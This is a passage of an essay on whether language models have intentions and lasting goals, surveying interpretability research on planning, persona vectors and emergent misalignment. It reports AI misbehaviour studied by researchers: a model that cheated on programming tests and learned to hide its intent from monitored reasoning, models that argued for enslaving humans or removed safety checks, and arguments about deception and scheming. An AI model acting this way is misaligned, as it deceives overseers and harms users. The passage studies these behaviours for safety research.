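The candidates do less well on reaching ahead to later output. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams cites evidence that both can concern output at least ten tokens later. Ten tokens is about the length of a line of verse, which is a much shorter span than that of an intention to go on holiday next summer. The evidence is also weaker for function vectors than for rhymes. When Todd and colleagues tested function vectors with ordinary sentences, they kept adding the vector at every new token, so the results don't show that the state lasts or has delayed effects by itself.

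The rhyme experiment gives better evidence of planning than the work on function vectors does. Features for rhyming with "it" activate candidate words that rhyme, much as a person who intends to travel looks for a flight. The selected word then affects which words the model writes before it. Williams knows of no comparable evidence for function vectors, because research on them wasn't designed to find relations of this kind. Adding three vectors together shows that tasks have parts, but it doesn't show that a model that has adopted a task looks for ways to carry it out.

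Williams is most doubtful about commitment. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" are both active, and both influence the words that follow. An intention is supposed to settle which option a person pursues. Someone who wants to visit both Denmark and Thailand next summer should stop making arrangements for Thailand once they have settled on Denmark. The model seems only to lean towards one word. Williams suggests that if it wrote the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with another word the rest.

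The line in this example varies only because the program that picks each token often does so at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. When Lindsey and colleagues had it always pick the most likely token, the model wrote the same line every time. The real difficulty is that the two words are active together, however the program picks tokens.

Friedman and Duede reply that people also plan for alternatives. Drawing on the philosopher Sarah Paul's work, they point out that a sensible planner has a backup plan and lets it affect how they carry out the main one. A traveller may choose a hotel near the railway station in case their flight is cancelled and still intend to fly. Friedman and Duede think that a model writing towards one word while another remains active may be doing something similar.

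The reply shows that commitment is compatible with an active alternative, but not that the model is committed to "rabbit". A backup plan is held in reserve. The traveller will take the train only if the flight falls through, and until then makes no attempt to board it. Nothing that Lindsey and colleagues report shows that "habit" is held in reserve in this way. The model did switch to "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", but it would also do so if "habit" were just the second-strongest candidate.

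A clearer case would resemble the Sokoban network, in which competing routes for a box suppressed each other until one remained. Researchers could look for this in a language model by measuring the influence of "rabbit" and "habit" at each step of the line. If "habit" lost its influence once the line began and regained it only when something blocked "rabbit", the model would have "rabbit" as its plan and "habit" as a fallback.

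The words already written may supply some of the missing commitment. The model can't take them back, so each one narrows what can follow, even if no internal state ever determined the ending. After "His hunger was like a starving", for example, almost no word fits except an animal's name, and "habit" makes no sense. The regeneration test in *What's the plan?* measures this effect.

| Mark of intention | Function vectors | Output features in the rhyme experiment |
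|---|---|---|
| Directs behaviour | Yes, though perhaps only while the model is writing | Yes, with the same qualification |
| Reaches ahead in time | A little, on weaker evidence | About one line of verse |
| Abstract content | Yes, but tied to the form of the answer | Yes for "rhyme with *it*", less so for "rabbit" |
| Commitment | Not shown | Doubtful, because rival words stay active |
| Place in planning | Not shown | Fairly good evidence |

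### Plans written as sentences

So far the search has been for intentions in a model's activations, but many systems now also write down their plans. A language agent is a program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences and feeds the relevant ones back to a language model whenever the agent has to act. In a well-known 2023 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 25 such agents lived in a simulated town. One agent, Isabella, began with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at a café, then invited customers, collected decorations and asked a friend to help.

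Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like these have beliefs, desires and plans even by Fodor's standards. According to Friedman and Duede, those standards require content, causal powers and broad agreement with common-sense psychology. A stored sentence about holding a party at five o'clock has content, since the party may or may not take place. It has causal powers because the program gives it to the model, and the model's reply determines what the agent does. The agent also behaves roughly as common sense would predict for someone with that plan.

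The argument is strong against anyone who requires intentional states to be functionally discrete. A programmer can delete the line about the party and leave every other line unchanged. Henry underwent the same kind of change when he forgot about his car keys. The sentences also have parts with their own meanings, which Fodor thought was necessary for thoughts. The agent meets these requirements more clearly than any human has been shown to.

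Written plans can also meet the criteria for intention that output features had trouble meeting. They can concern next week as easily as the next token, they can be as abstract as "hold a party" or list every step, and new plans can refer to old ones. Whether a plan is a commitment depends on how the agent treats it after writing it. When Park and colleagues interviewed the seven agents who had been invited to the party but hadn't come, three said they had other commitments. The other four said they were interested in going but had made no plan to go that day, which sounds very much like a desire without an intention.

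If a language model agent's only record of yesterday's decision is a sentence in a file, its plan cannot survive without that file. The intention would then belong to the model and the file together. One objection is that the sentence affects the agent only because the model interprets it, so perhaps the intention lies in the model and the file is just a reminder, like a shopping list. But the model, unlike a shopper who could have remembered the items anyway, has no other way to recall its decision.

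A more serious objection is that what a model writes may not be what drives it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a model they were training on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests pass without writing working code, and it often discussed this openly in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. Anyone reading only its reasoning would have thought it had largely stopped.

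This counts more heavily against reasoning that a model writes just before acting than against plans it stores for later. The network that writes such reasoning is still running when the model acts, and its activations can carry information that never appears in the text. A stored plan may be the only thing that connects Monday's decision with Tuesday's action. Even then, the model's weights could hold a preference that isn't in the plan but affects how the model carries it out. Researchers can test a written plan by changing it. If they change the party's time in an agent's file to six o'clock and the agent then invites people for six, the plan is affecting what the agent does.

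Written reasoning can also help show when an agent decides what to do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks an agent's preferred action through its reasoning. The preference changed six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. Before that point, 68% of the sentences were about interpreting the situation, compared with 29% afterwards.

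This looks like deliberation followed by a decision, and Bratman would expect the question to stay closed once the agent had decided. However, the researchers identified the point of commitment in retrospect, as the last time the preference changed. A preference that could easily have changed again, but happened not to, would also count as commitment. They could test for intention by introducing a reason for another action after the preference had settled. An agent that had formed an intention should usually ignore a weak reason but reconsider if given a strong one.

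### Intentions towards a listener

In 2025 the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye denied that language models can have the right intentions for meaningful speech. On a traditional view, which Williams describes in his interview, to assert something is to speak with the intention that the hearer come to believe it. Williams's candidates don't directly refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the "rabbit" features concern a word and a function vector concerns a task, and neither is about what a reader will believe.

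Some evidence that language models have intentions comes from their behaviour. By Ward and colleagues' definition, GPT-4 intended to get a user with a possible heart attack to seek help. But their example of the explosives instructions shows how such a behavioural test can mislead, and they didn't examine the model's internal states.

A better test would combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would look for a state that is present before the model starts its answer and represents the user as coming to believe something. They would change that state and see whether the model chose different words to suit the new aim. They would also tell the model that the user already held the belief, and see whether it stopped trying to persuade the user. If models repeatedly failed such tests, that would support Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, but only for those models.

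They claim that language models cannot have the relevant states, which is much harder to establish than that present models lack them. Learning to predict text does not obviously rule out such states, since it did not rule out planning a rhyme. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams, Rajcic, Søgaard and colleagues consider a similar denial about art. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs, and argue from experimental evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

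Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's sentences might still mean something. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that these sentences can be true or false because of the intentions of the programmers, who designed the system to answer questions with true sentences. Similarly, a pocket calculator that displays 12 as the sum of 5 and 6 is wrong, although it intends nothing.

This defence of meaning weakens one argument that language models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald took GPT-4's invented name for Robespierre as some evidence that the model had intended to refer to him. But if the designers' intentions are enough to make the name refer to him, the model needn't have had any intentions of its own.

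## Whether a network's broad goals sit in one place

A plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasts for one line of verse. People also have motives, such as a wish to be kind or to get rich, that last for years and affect many plans. If a language model has anything similar, it must depend on the weights, because nothing else carries over from one conversation to the next unless the model keeps notes. The motive might sit in one part of the network, which researchers could find and change, or it might be a pattern in everything the network has learned to do.

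### A goal store and a planner

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts two ways a system could pursue goals. In the clean design, a "goal slot" holds the goal and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" works out how to achieve it. The engine includes a model of the world and an ability to reason about means and ends. If training changed only the goal in the slot, the same engine would immediately start pursuing the new one.

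For example, suppose the engine predicts the results of each action as a list of numbers, *p*, and the slot holds a list, *g*, of how much each result matters. The engine picks the action with the highest *g·p*. A mouse at a fork predicts (1, 0) for going left, which leads to the cheese, and (0, 1) for going right, which leads to the corner. It goes left if *g* = (1, 0) and right if *g* = (0, 1), with the same predictions in both cases. The goal in this design is functionally discrete because one can replace it without changing the mouse's beliefs.

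In the messy design, apparent goal-seeking comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that become active in different situations. For example, the mouse might turn towards anything yellow nearby, or move up whenever a passage opens. There is no list *g* to replace, and it is hard to separate what the mouse wants from what it believes and can do.

Carlsmith illustrates the mixture of values and abilities with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror. Bob's compassion affects his skill as well as his aims, so swapping his values for Fred's would also change his abilities.

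Carlsmith thinks of this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can often work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, which seems to take a general planner. But they may also grab a cookie from a jar as they pass it, without having decided to. General reasoning is more useful when tasks vary, and habits help when someone has to act quickly in a familiar setting. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, though those instincts may fail in another market. Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him, partly because even the cleanest planner is made of small computations that have no goals.

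### Goals as a summary of habits

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that there is little reason to expect a trained network to have a "goal slot", a single place that holds its goals. They were answering the claim that advanced AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because far more of their possible goals would lead to scheming than to good behaviour. On that account, training selects a goal, which then produces behaviour. Belrose and Pope think training instead produces many habits, each active in certain contexts, which people may then summarise with the word "goal". They count Dennett among the philosophers who hold a similar view.

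One argument against a separate module for a network's broad goals is that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules. As a critic pointed out, it doesn't follow that the finished network has no modules. Evolution shaped organisms as wholes, and they still have separate organs. The Sokoban network also developed largely separate channels for its plans, although its designers trained it as a whole.

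Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner goal might not explain much even if a system had one. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The second program's explicit objective wouldn't make the system blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits. Given enough proposals, the system would pick plans that happened to fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. The example shows that a system's stored goal can differ from the goal that best describes its behaviour. It doesn't show that trained networks lack stored goals, since the hospital's system has one.

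Belrose and Pope's remaining argument concerns Jerry Fodor's objection to the theory of natural selection, which was that selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots. They think there is no precise fact about which of these a frog aims at, because all real representations are vague. This is plausible, but a state with vague content can still be a separate part of the frog. A single group of cells might do the detecting, whether we describe it as detecting flies or dots.

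A critic defended goal slots by appealing to general problem-solving. People solve a large new problem by breaking it into smaller ones and applying the same methods to each. A network that did this would need some way to specify which problem its problem-solver should work on, which would be something like a goal slot. However, the critic doubted that the way today's networks learn favours such a general method, and thought Belrose and Pope were probably right about language models but wrong about people.

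This argument supports a slot for the current task better than it supports a lasting motive. The prompt already serves as such a slot in language models, and function vectors help carry information about the task from there to the answer. Why a model does what users ask, and why it refuses some requests, is a separate question.

Another reply is that some people seem to organise their lives around a goal, and some change to their brains would presumably make them pursue a different one. Anyone who denies that networks can have inner goals must therefore explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people. This reply is effective against a general proof that inner goals are impossible. It is weaker evidence that goals are stored in one place, because nobody has found such a place in a human brain, and changing many habits at once could also change what a person pursues.

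### Deception without a deceptive part

If a network's goals can be patterns in the whole network, bad goals can be too. Nate Soares makes this case about deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He thinks researchers who hoped to make AI systems honest by training against every sign of deception wrongly treated deceptiveness as a simple property of certain thoughts.

His argument begins with an AI that has some objective, in a situation where deceiving its operators would help achieve it. To be useful, the AI must have learned general methods for noticing and exploiting helpful facts, such as looking at a problem from another angle, or restating it more abstractly, solving that version and translating the answer back. None of these methods is deceptive and each is useful in many tasks, but together they can produce a plan that works by deceiving people. For example, an AI could restate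 its problem as finding the quickest route through a network of points, one of which causes delays. Avoiding that point is ordinary route-planning, even if it stands for a human inspector. Training the AI not to avoid slow points would make it worse at planning in general.

On this account, deception can be like the chess program's habit of bringing out its queen early. Such deception would belong to the whole system, so researchers could inspect each part and find nothing deceptive to remove. Soares sees two ways to prevent it. Developers could make sure that deception never helps the AI, or they could understand the AI's thinking well enough to stop harmless methods from combining to produce deception.

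Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Xu also thought that the AI in Soares's scenario did not seem to understand the consequences of its actions. The objection is serious because an AI that understood and reported where its plan led would reveal the deception, even if each step looked innocent. Soares replied that the hard part is getting the AI to care about reporting, and that shallow training in honest reporting may not carry over to new situations any better than training against deception.

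The disagreement is then about whether training can give a network a general motive such as honesty, which experiments can address. Soares's argument also assumes that the AI has objectives for deception to serve. Even if the argument is right that deceptiveness needs no dedicated mechanism, those objectives might need one.

### Bad code and broad hostility

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued for enslaving humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of the Qwen model built for coding. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. Since the educational examples also contained flaws, the models seem to have learned from the motives the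 answers implied.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' aims for it, and "emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to be hostile in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

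They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into features like those in the rhyme experiment, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad training, tried steering with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed them. They could distinguish every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one by the change in this feature's activity alone.

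Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a second copy on good answers in the same field. Another model then judged the answers to eight open-ended questions, each asked thirty times. The last column below shows the results of steering a well-behaved model with a single feature while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

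| Model | Misaligned after good answers | Misaligned after harmful answers | Misaligned with one feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0% | 25.4–35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0–0.4% | 16.7–27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0–0.4% | 22.9–27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0–0.4% | 20.7–26.7% | 16.3% |

In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features picked at random from those that training had changed most. On average, these produced misaligned answers in at most 0.2% of cases, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing a network. But only about a fifth of the features chosen for their apparent meaning caused misalignment.

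Steering also reduced misalignment. Subtracting a feature associated with megalomaniac declarations brought the rate close to 1% in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2. Adding a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced Llama's rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. However, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reverse it. Steering can evidently make a model hostile through a different mechanism than training did, so if adding a direction produces a motive, that doesn't show the motive was already there.

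### How a small change spreads

Wang and colleagues also describe work by Edward Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment by changing a single matrix of weights in the simplest possible way. If *W* is the matrix, and *u* and *w* are two lists of numbers, the new matrix is

*W′* = *W* + *uw*ᵀ

For any input *x*, the output changes by *u*(*w·x*), which always lies along *u* but varies in size with the input. If *w·x* is about the same for every input, the training in effect adds a constant amount of *u* to everything the model processes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that this is equivalent to permanent steering. This is one way weights can hold a lasting motive in a single identifiable change.

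It may also explain why training on a narrow task has broad effects. 6,000 pieces of code could not teach a model hostile opinions about politics and dinner guests, so the ability to produce them must already be in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that certain directions act as gateways to a whole range of existing responses. They note in support that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the direction determines which later computations take place. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that general hostility is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task.

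Soligo and colleagues had earlier extracted a single direction from one misaligned model. Removing it from other misaligned models trained on different data also made them better behaved, which is good evidence of a shared component. They also found directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the shared component isn't the only one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full mixture of bad behaviour in any of the trained models.

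In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in 8 models after training on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. If "misaligned" covers several tendencies that usually rise together, a search for the one place where misalignment is stored may wrongly assume that it is a single thing.

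### Directions for character traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find such directions for traits that researchers choose in advance. To find one for evil, they prompt a model to behave in an evil way and then in a harmless way. If *h₊* is the average activation during the evil answers and *h₋* the average during the harmless ones, the persona vector is

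*v* = *h₊* − *h₋*

Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up. The vectors predicted how narrow training would change a model's character, and steering with them strengthened or weakened the traits.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these vectors in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved during training. They extracted working vectors after 0.22% of the initial training on text. These pointed in a rather different direction from the final vectors but could still steer the finished assistant. The vector for evil reached full strength early, whereas the one for humour had barely appeared by the end. Later training on people's preferences between answers weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy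 vectors.

These directions therefore exist before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. Like the state for "rabbit", a direction for cruelty could have begun by helping the model predict text and later come to control the model's own answers.

More than one direction can also control the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, with a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy. The best role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the specific vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. The vectors may all act on the same later mechanism, or there may be several ways to make a model less sycophantic.

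*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that persona vectors are poor controls for adjusting a model's traits and are more useful for showing which traits training has encouraged or discouraged. Traits that a model already shows by default act as anchors, while two traits that respond well to steering can interfere with each other. This differs considerably from a network whose goal is stored in one place and can simply be replaced.

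### A direction for preferred tasks

A personality trait is not a desire, since a cruel person may want all sorts of things. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) looked for something closer to desire in Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model. The researcher offered it pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and recorded which one it did. From choices among 10,000 tasks, the researcher gave each task a score *μ* such that

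probability of choosing A over B = Φ(*μ_A* − *μ_B*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 84%. Maths and fiction scored highest, and the model avoided harmful requests. The scores hardly changed when the researcher repeated the measurement.

The researcher then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations while the model read a single task. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores of new tasks, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was still 0.82 when the researcher trained the probe on eleven of twelve topics and tested it on the remaining one, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognise maths. A program that used only the wording of the tasks reached a correlation of 0.35.

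If a probe detects a model's preference for a task rather than just the task's topic, its readings should change when the model's preferences change. Telling the model "You hate cheese" changed both its choices about cheese-related tasks and the probe's readings. For tasks on the topics named in such instructions, the two changes had a correlation of 0.95.

The probe also worked for some invented characters. It predicted the preferences of a practical Midwesterner and a devotee of beauty fairly well (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73), but those of a villain less well (0.38). For a sadist who preferred harmful requests to everything else, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.16). Beckmann and Butlin cite a result by Gilg and colleagues in which a preference direction tracked an evil persona's preference for writing phishing messages, so such transfer can occur, but the sadist result shows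 that it doesn't always. A probe trained on the villain's choices did predict the sadist's (0.68), which suggests that the characters' preferences are represented partly in the same way.

The evidence that this direction drives choices is weaker. Adding it while the model read one task and subtracting it while the model read the other shifted the choice by about 17%, and only when the model was already undecided between the two tasks. A random direction had no effect. The direction probably contributes to choices, but they must depend mostly on something else. It could also represent how much the current character would like each task, in which case the model may be predicting a desire rather than having one.

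### How far trained motives carry over

If a network stored its broad goals in one place, training that changed those goals should change its behaviour in all situations. If it had only habits, training should mostly affect situations similar to the training examples. Results so far include both patterns.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of narrow training changing a model's behavior broadly, and narrow training can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its malicious answers. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers malicious. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so that habit is at least partly separable from the general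 hostility.

Such recoveries may be less impressive than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect depended on differences in answer length. After removing those differences, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models, but they found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change.

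Cheating on programming tests spreads less widely to other behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat gave no malicious answers on their main test, but were more likely to claim to have used tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of their task. The toxic persona feature was somewhat more active in the GPT-4o version. A motive can therefore extend beyond the trained behaviour and still fall well short of general hostility.

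Attempts to train good motives have also had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing, even though giving advice is a very different activity. Training on cases that resembled the test instead improved test scores, but separate audits showed no benefit. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that work on Claude's character often affects only narrow contexts.

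These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' experiments include one case where the training carried over and one where it didn't. A likely explanation is that training makes whatever change most easily improves the score. When an existing direction, such as one for a kind of character, accounts for many of the examples, training shifts that direction and behaviour changes widely. When a few local habits are enough, training adds those instead. If so, a network can represent one motive as a single direction and another as a set of separate habits, depending partly on the training data.

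### Does the motive belong to a character?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models are best understood as playing roles. A model trained on human writing can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a conspiracy theorist or a Shakespearean villain. On this view, when a chatbot says it wants to help, the wish belongs to the helpful assistant it is playing. The network only produces what that character would say, as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without wanting to kill anyone.

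Emergent misalignment fits this view well. The badly trained o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Vetter and colleagues found that the features behind misalignment respond strongly to web pages about villains and domination. Models became coherently hostile in up to 10.8% of cases when trained on questions and answers that another model had written from this material, but not when trained on the pages themselves. They suggest, as one interpretation, that the training attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one.

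Beckmann and Butlin think the role-play view needs revising because some characters are much more stable than it implies. They discuss a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' activations for each. In Gemma 2, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction in all three models ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher or librarian, to fantastical ones. Ordinary conversations stayed near the assistant end unless something drew the model away.

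One of Lu and colleagues' conversations gradually led a Qwen model to say that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took the stored activations from the model's earlier replies and shifted them back towards the assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten. Afterwards it called itself a language model every time. The character evidently depended on internal states that persisted from earlier replies, rather than being worked out afresh from the text alone.

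Other cited work suggests that playing a role differs from changing character. When models played historical figures, their representations of true and false statements stayed largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that researchers have pushed deeper into the role does not.

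The comparison with a novelist is weakest here. A novelist has other motives, such as finishing the book, that explain why the murderer's lines are on the page, but nobody has identified comparable motives in the network behind the assistant. If an assistant deletes someone's files because its current character would, that person still loses the files, even if the motive belongs only to the character. The role-play view does change where researchers should expect to find a motive. The shifting preferences in Gemma 3 suggest that a motive may exist only while a particular character is active. If so, it would be a mistake to search the weights for motives that belong to the network as a whole.

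### A control point or a goal

A direction for misalignment could affect many kinds of behaviour without being a goal, just as the level of alcohol in a person's blood does. A high level makes some people rude, reckless and careless with money all at once, and lowering it improves all three.

In the clean design, the goal *g* specifies which outcomes matter, and the planner picks actions for their predicted effects on those outcomes. A shared direction could work differently. Suppose a network has many habits, and habit *i* has the strength

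*sᵢ* + *αcᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the habit's ordinary strength, *α* is the amount of the shared direction, and *cᵢ* is how much the direction affects that habit. If *cᵢ* is positive for lying, boasting and giving reckless advice, raising *α* strengthens all three, and lowering it weakens them. Someone steering the network could then control all three habits by changing *α* alone, even though no part of the network represents an outcome that the habits are meant to bring about.

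The published results on emergent misalignment look more like this than like a goal, since bad medical advice and suggestions for robbing a bank serve no obvious common purpose. Vetter and colleagues do report that most of the features that cause misalignment produce talk of power and control, which could be the content of a goal. But a model can talk about ruling the world in answer to a question without choosing its actions in order to rule it. To show that a model was choosing its actions this way, researchers would have to vary which actions led to power and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

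The preference direction comes closer, because it ranks particular tasks and changes when the model's preferences do. But it ranks tasks that someone else has given the model. A person who wants to do mathematics will look for a problem when nobody offers one, and no experiment has yet shown that this direction leads a model to do the same.

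## Evidence that could tell the cases apart

Steering can change a network's behaviour in similar ways whether or not the network has anything like an intention. An imagined household robot, controlled by a trained network, shows what other evidence would help. At breakfast the robot says it will make leek soup for dinner. It then cleans, buys leeks at the market, feeds the cat at four and starts cooking at five. It writes nothing down, and on other days it has made curry.

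The robot's intention to make soup could be localised in a few units that stay active from breakfast to dinner. It could also be a distributed but discrete state, such as a direction across thousands of units that also represent other things. Or the steps may come from separate habits, with no shared state behind them. Cold weather would prompt the robot to talk about soup at breakfast and to buy leeks at the market, and leeks on the counter at five would prompt it to chop them. Its behaviour would then be coherent even though no state in the network lasted all day.

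| Test | A few units carry the intention | A direction across many units carries it | There is no shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it in a new context: train a probe while the robot cleans, then use it at the market | The probe works and needs only those units | The probe works but needs many units | The probe fails, unless it detects something else that soup days have in common |
| Remove it for the rest of the day | Switching off those units ends the soup-making | Switching off a few units does little, but removing the direction ends the soup-making | Each removal stops one step; if someone else buys the leeks, the robot still makes soup |
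| Swap its content: while the robot cleans, copy in activity from a curry day | Copying those units makes it buy coconut milk and cook curry | Copying along the direction has the same effect | It still buys leeks, because nothing copied lasts until it reaches the market |
| Spare other abilities | It still feeds the cat and answers questions about soup, unless the units have other jobs | The same, if the direction hardly overlaps with others | Stopping every step means removing habits that it needs for other dishes |

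The two kinds of discrete state should produce much the same results and differ mainly in how many units are involved. A real network can also have features from more than one column. For example, edits to the Sokoban network's plan often redirected one box and left the agent able to solve the level, but the plan channels were not fully separate from the rest. Each test can also give a misleading result.

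### A probe can detect something else

If the robot makes soup on cold days, a probe that distinguishes soup days from curry days may only be detecting the weather. In that case, it would work both at the market and in the house without detecting any intention.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect something more general, namely whether a system pursues goals at all. Suppose someone produces half of a set of policies by picking a goal at random and working out how to achieve it, and the other half by picking actions at random. If a classifier gives a policy the probability *p* of belonging to the first half, its goal-directedness is

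*G* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

A policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4, because it is four times as likely to have come from pursuing a goal as from chance. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the state unchanged. Policies made for a goal did this less often.

To study language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama 2 on maths problems, with one copy learning from a single random token in each text and another from every token. They reasoned that the sparse feedback could stand in for a goal that is rewarded in only a few places and so takes foresight to reach. A classifier learned to tell the two copies apart by their activations. It also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, and it ranked models that had learned from ten tokens between the other two.

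This classifier detects how much of each text a model learned from. The experiment doesn't show that the one-token models pursued goals more than the others did, and Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal also applies to probes. If the robot makes soup whenever it has old vegetables, a probe for "make soup" may instead detect "use up the vegetables". Testing the probe on a day when the old vegetables go into a pie would show which goal it detects, but only if researchers think of the second goal.

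Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network, since different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then used probes to identify each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reading goals from activations, because weights are hard to compare across networks. Renumbering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing anything it does. The comparison is easier in the robot example, where the probe compares one network with itself on different days.

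A probe can also miss a state if researchers test for the wrong content. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice, whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal. The robot might have a lasting state that means "halfway to dinner". A probe for "soup" could miss that state, even though it coordinated the day's plan.

### Removing a part can change too little or too much

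If researchers remove the soup direction and the robot still makes soup, the network may have no shared state, or it may have a backup. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some normally idle parts of language models become active when researchers disable another part.

Researchers can check for a backup by recording which units become more active after the removal and disabling those too. If all the steps of making soup then stop, the network probably had a spare copy of one state. If only the chopping stops, separate habits are more likely.

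Removal can also disrupt more than the intention. Disabling the robot's vision would stop it from making soup, but the intention isn't in its vision. Testing the robot's other abilities helps guard against this mistake, but researchers may not test the relevant ones. For example, a robot that stops making soup but still feeds the cat may have lost the ability to plan any meal, rather than just the intention to make soup.

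### An edit can create the effect it seems to find

Swapping the content of a state looks like the most convincing test. Makelov and colleagues show how it can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0·*h₁* + 2·*h₂* + 1·*h₃*

The output always equals the input, and the information travels through the third unit. The first unit varies but affects nothing. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

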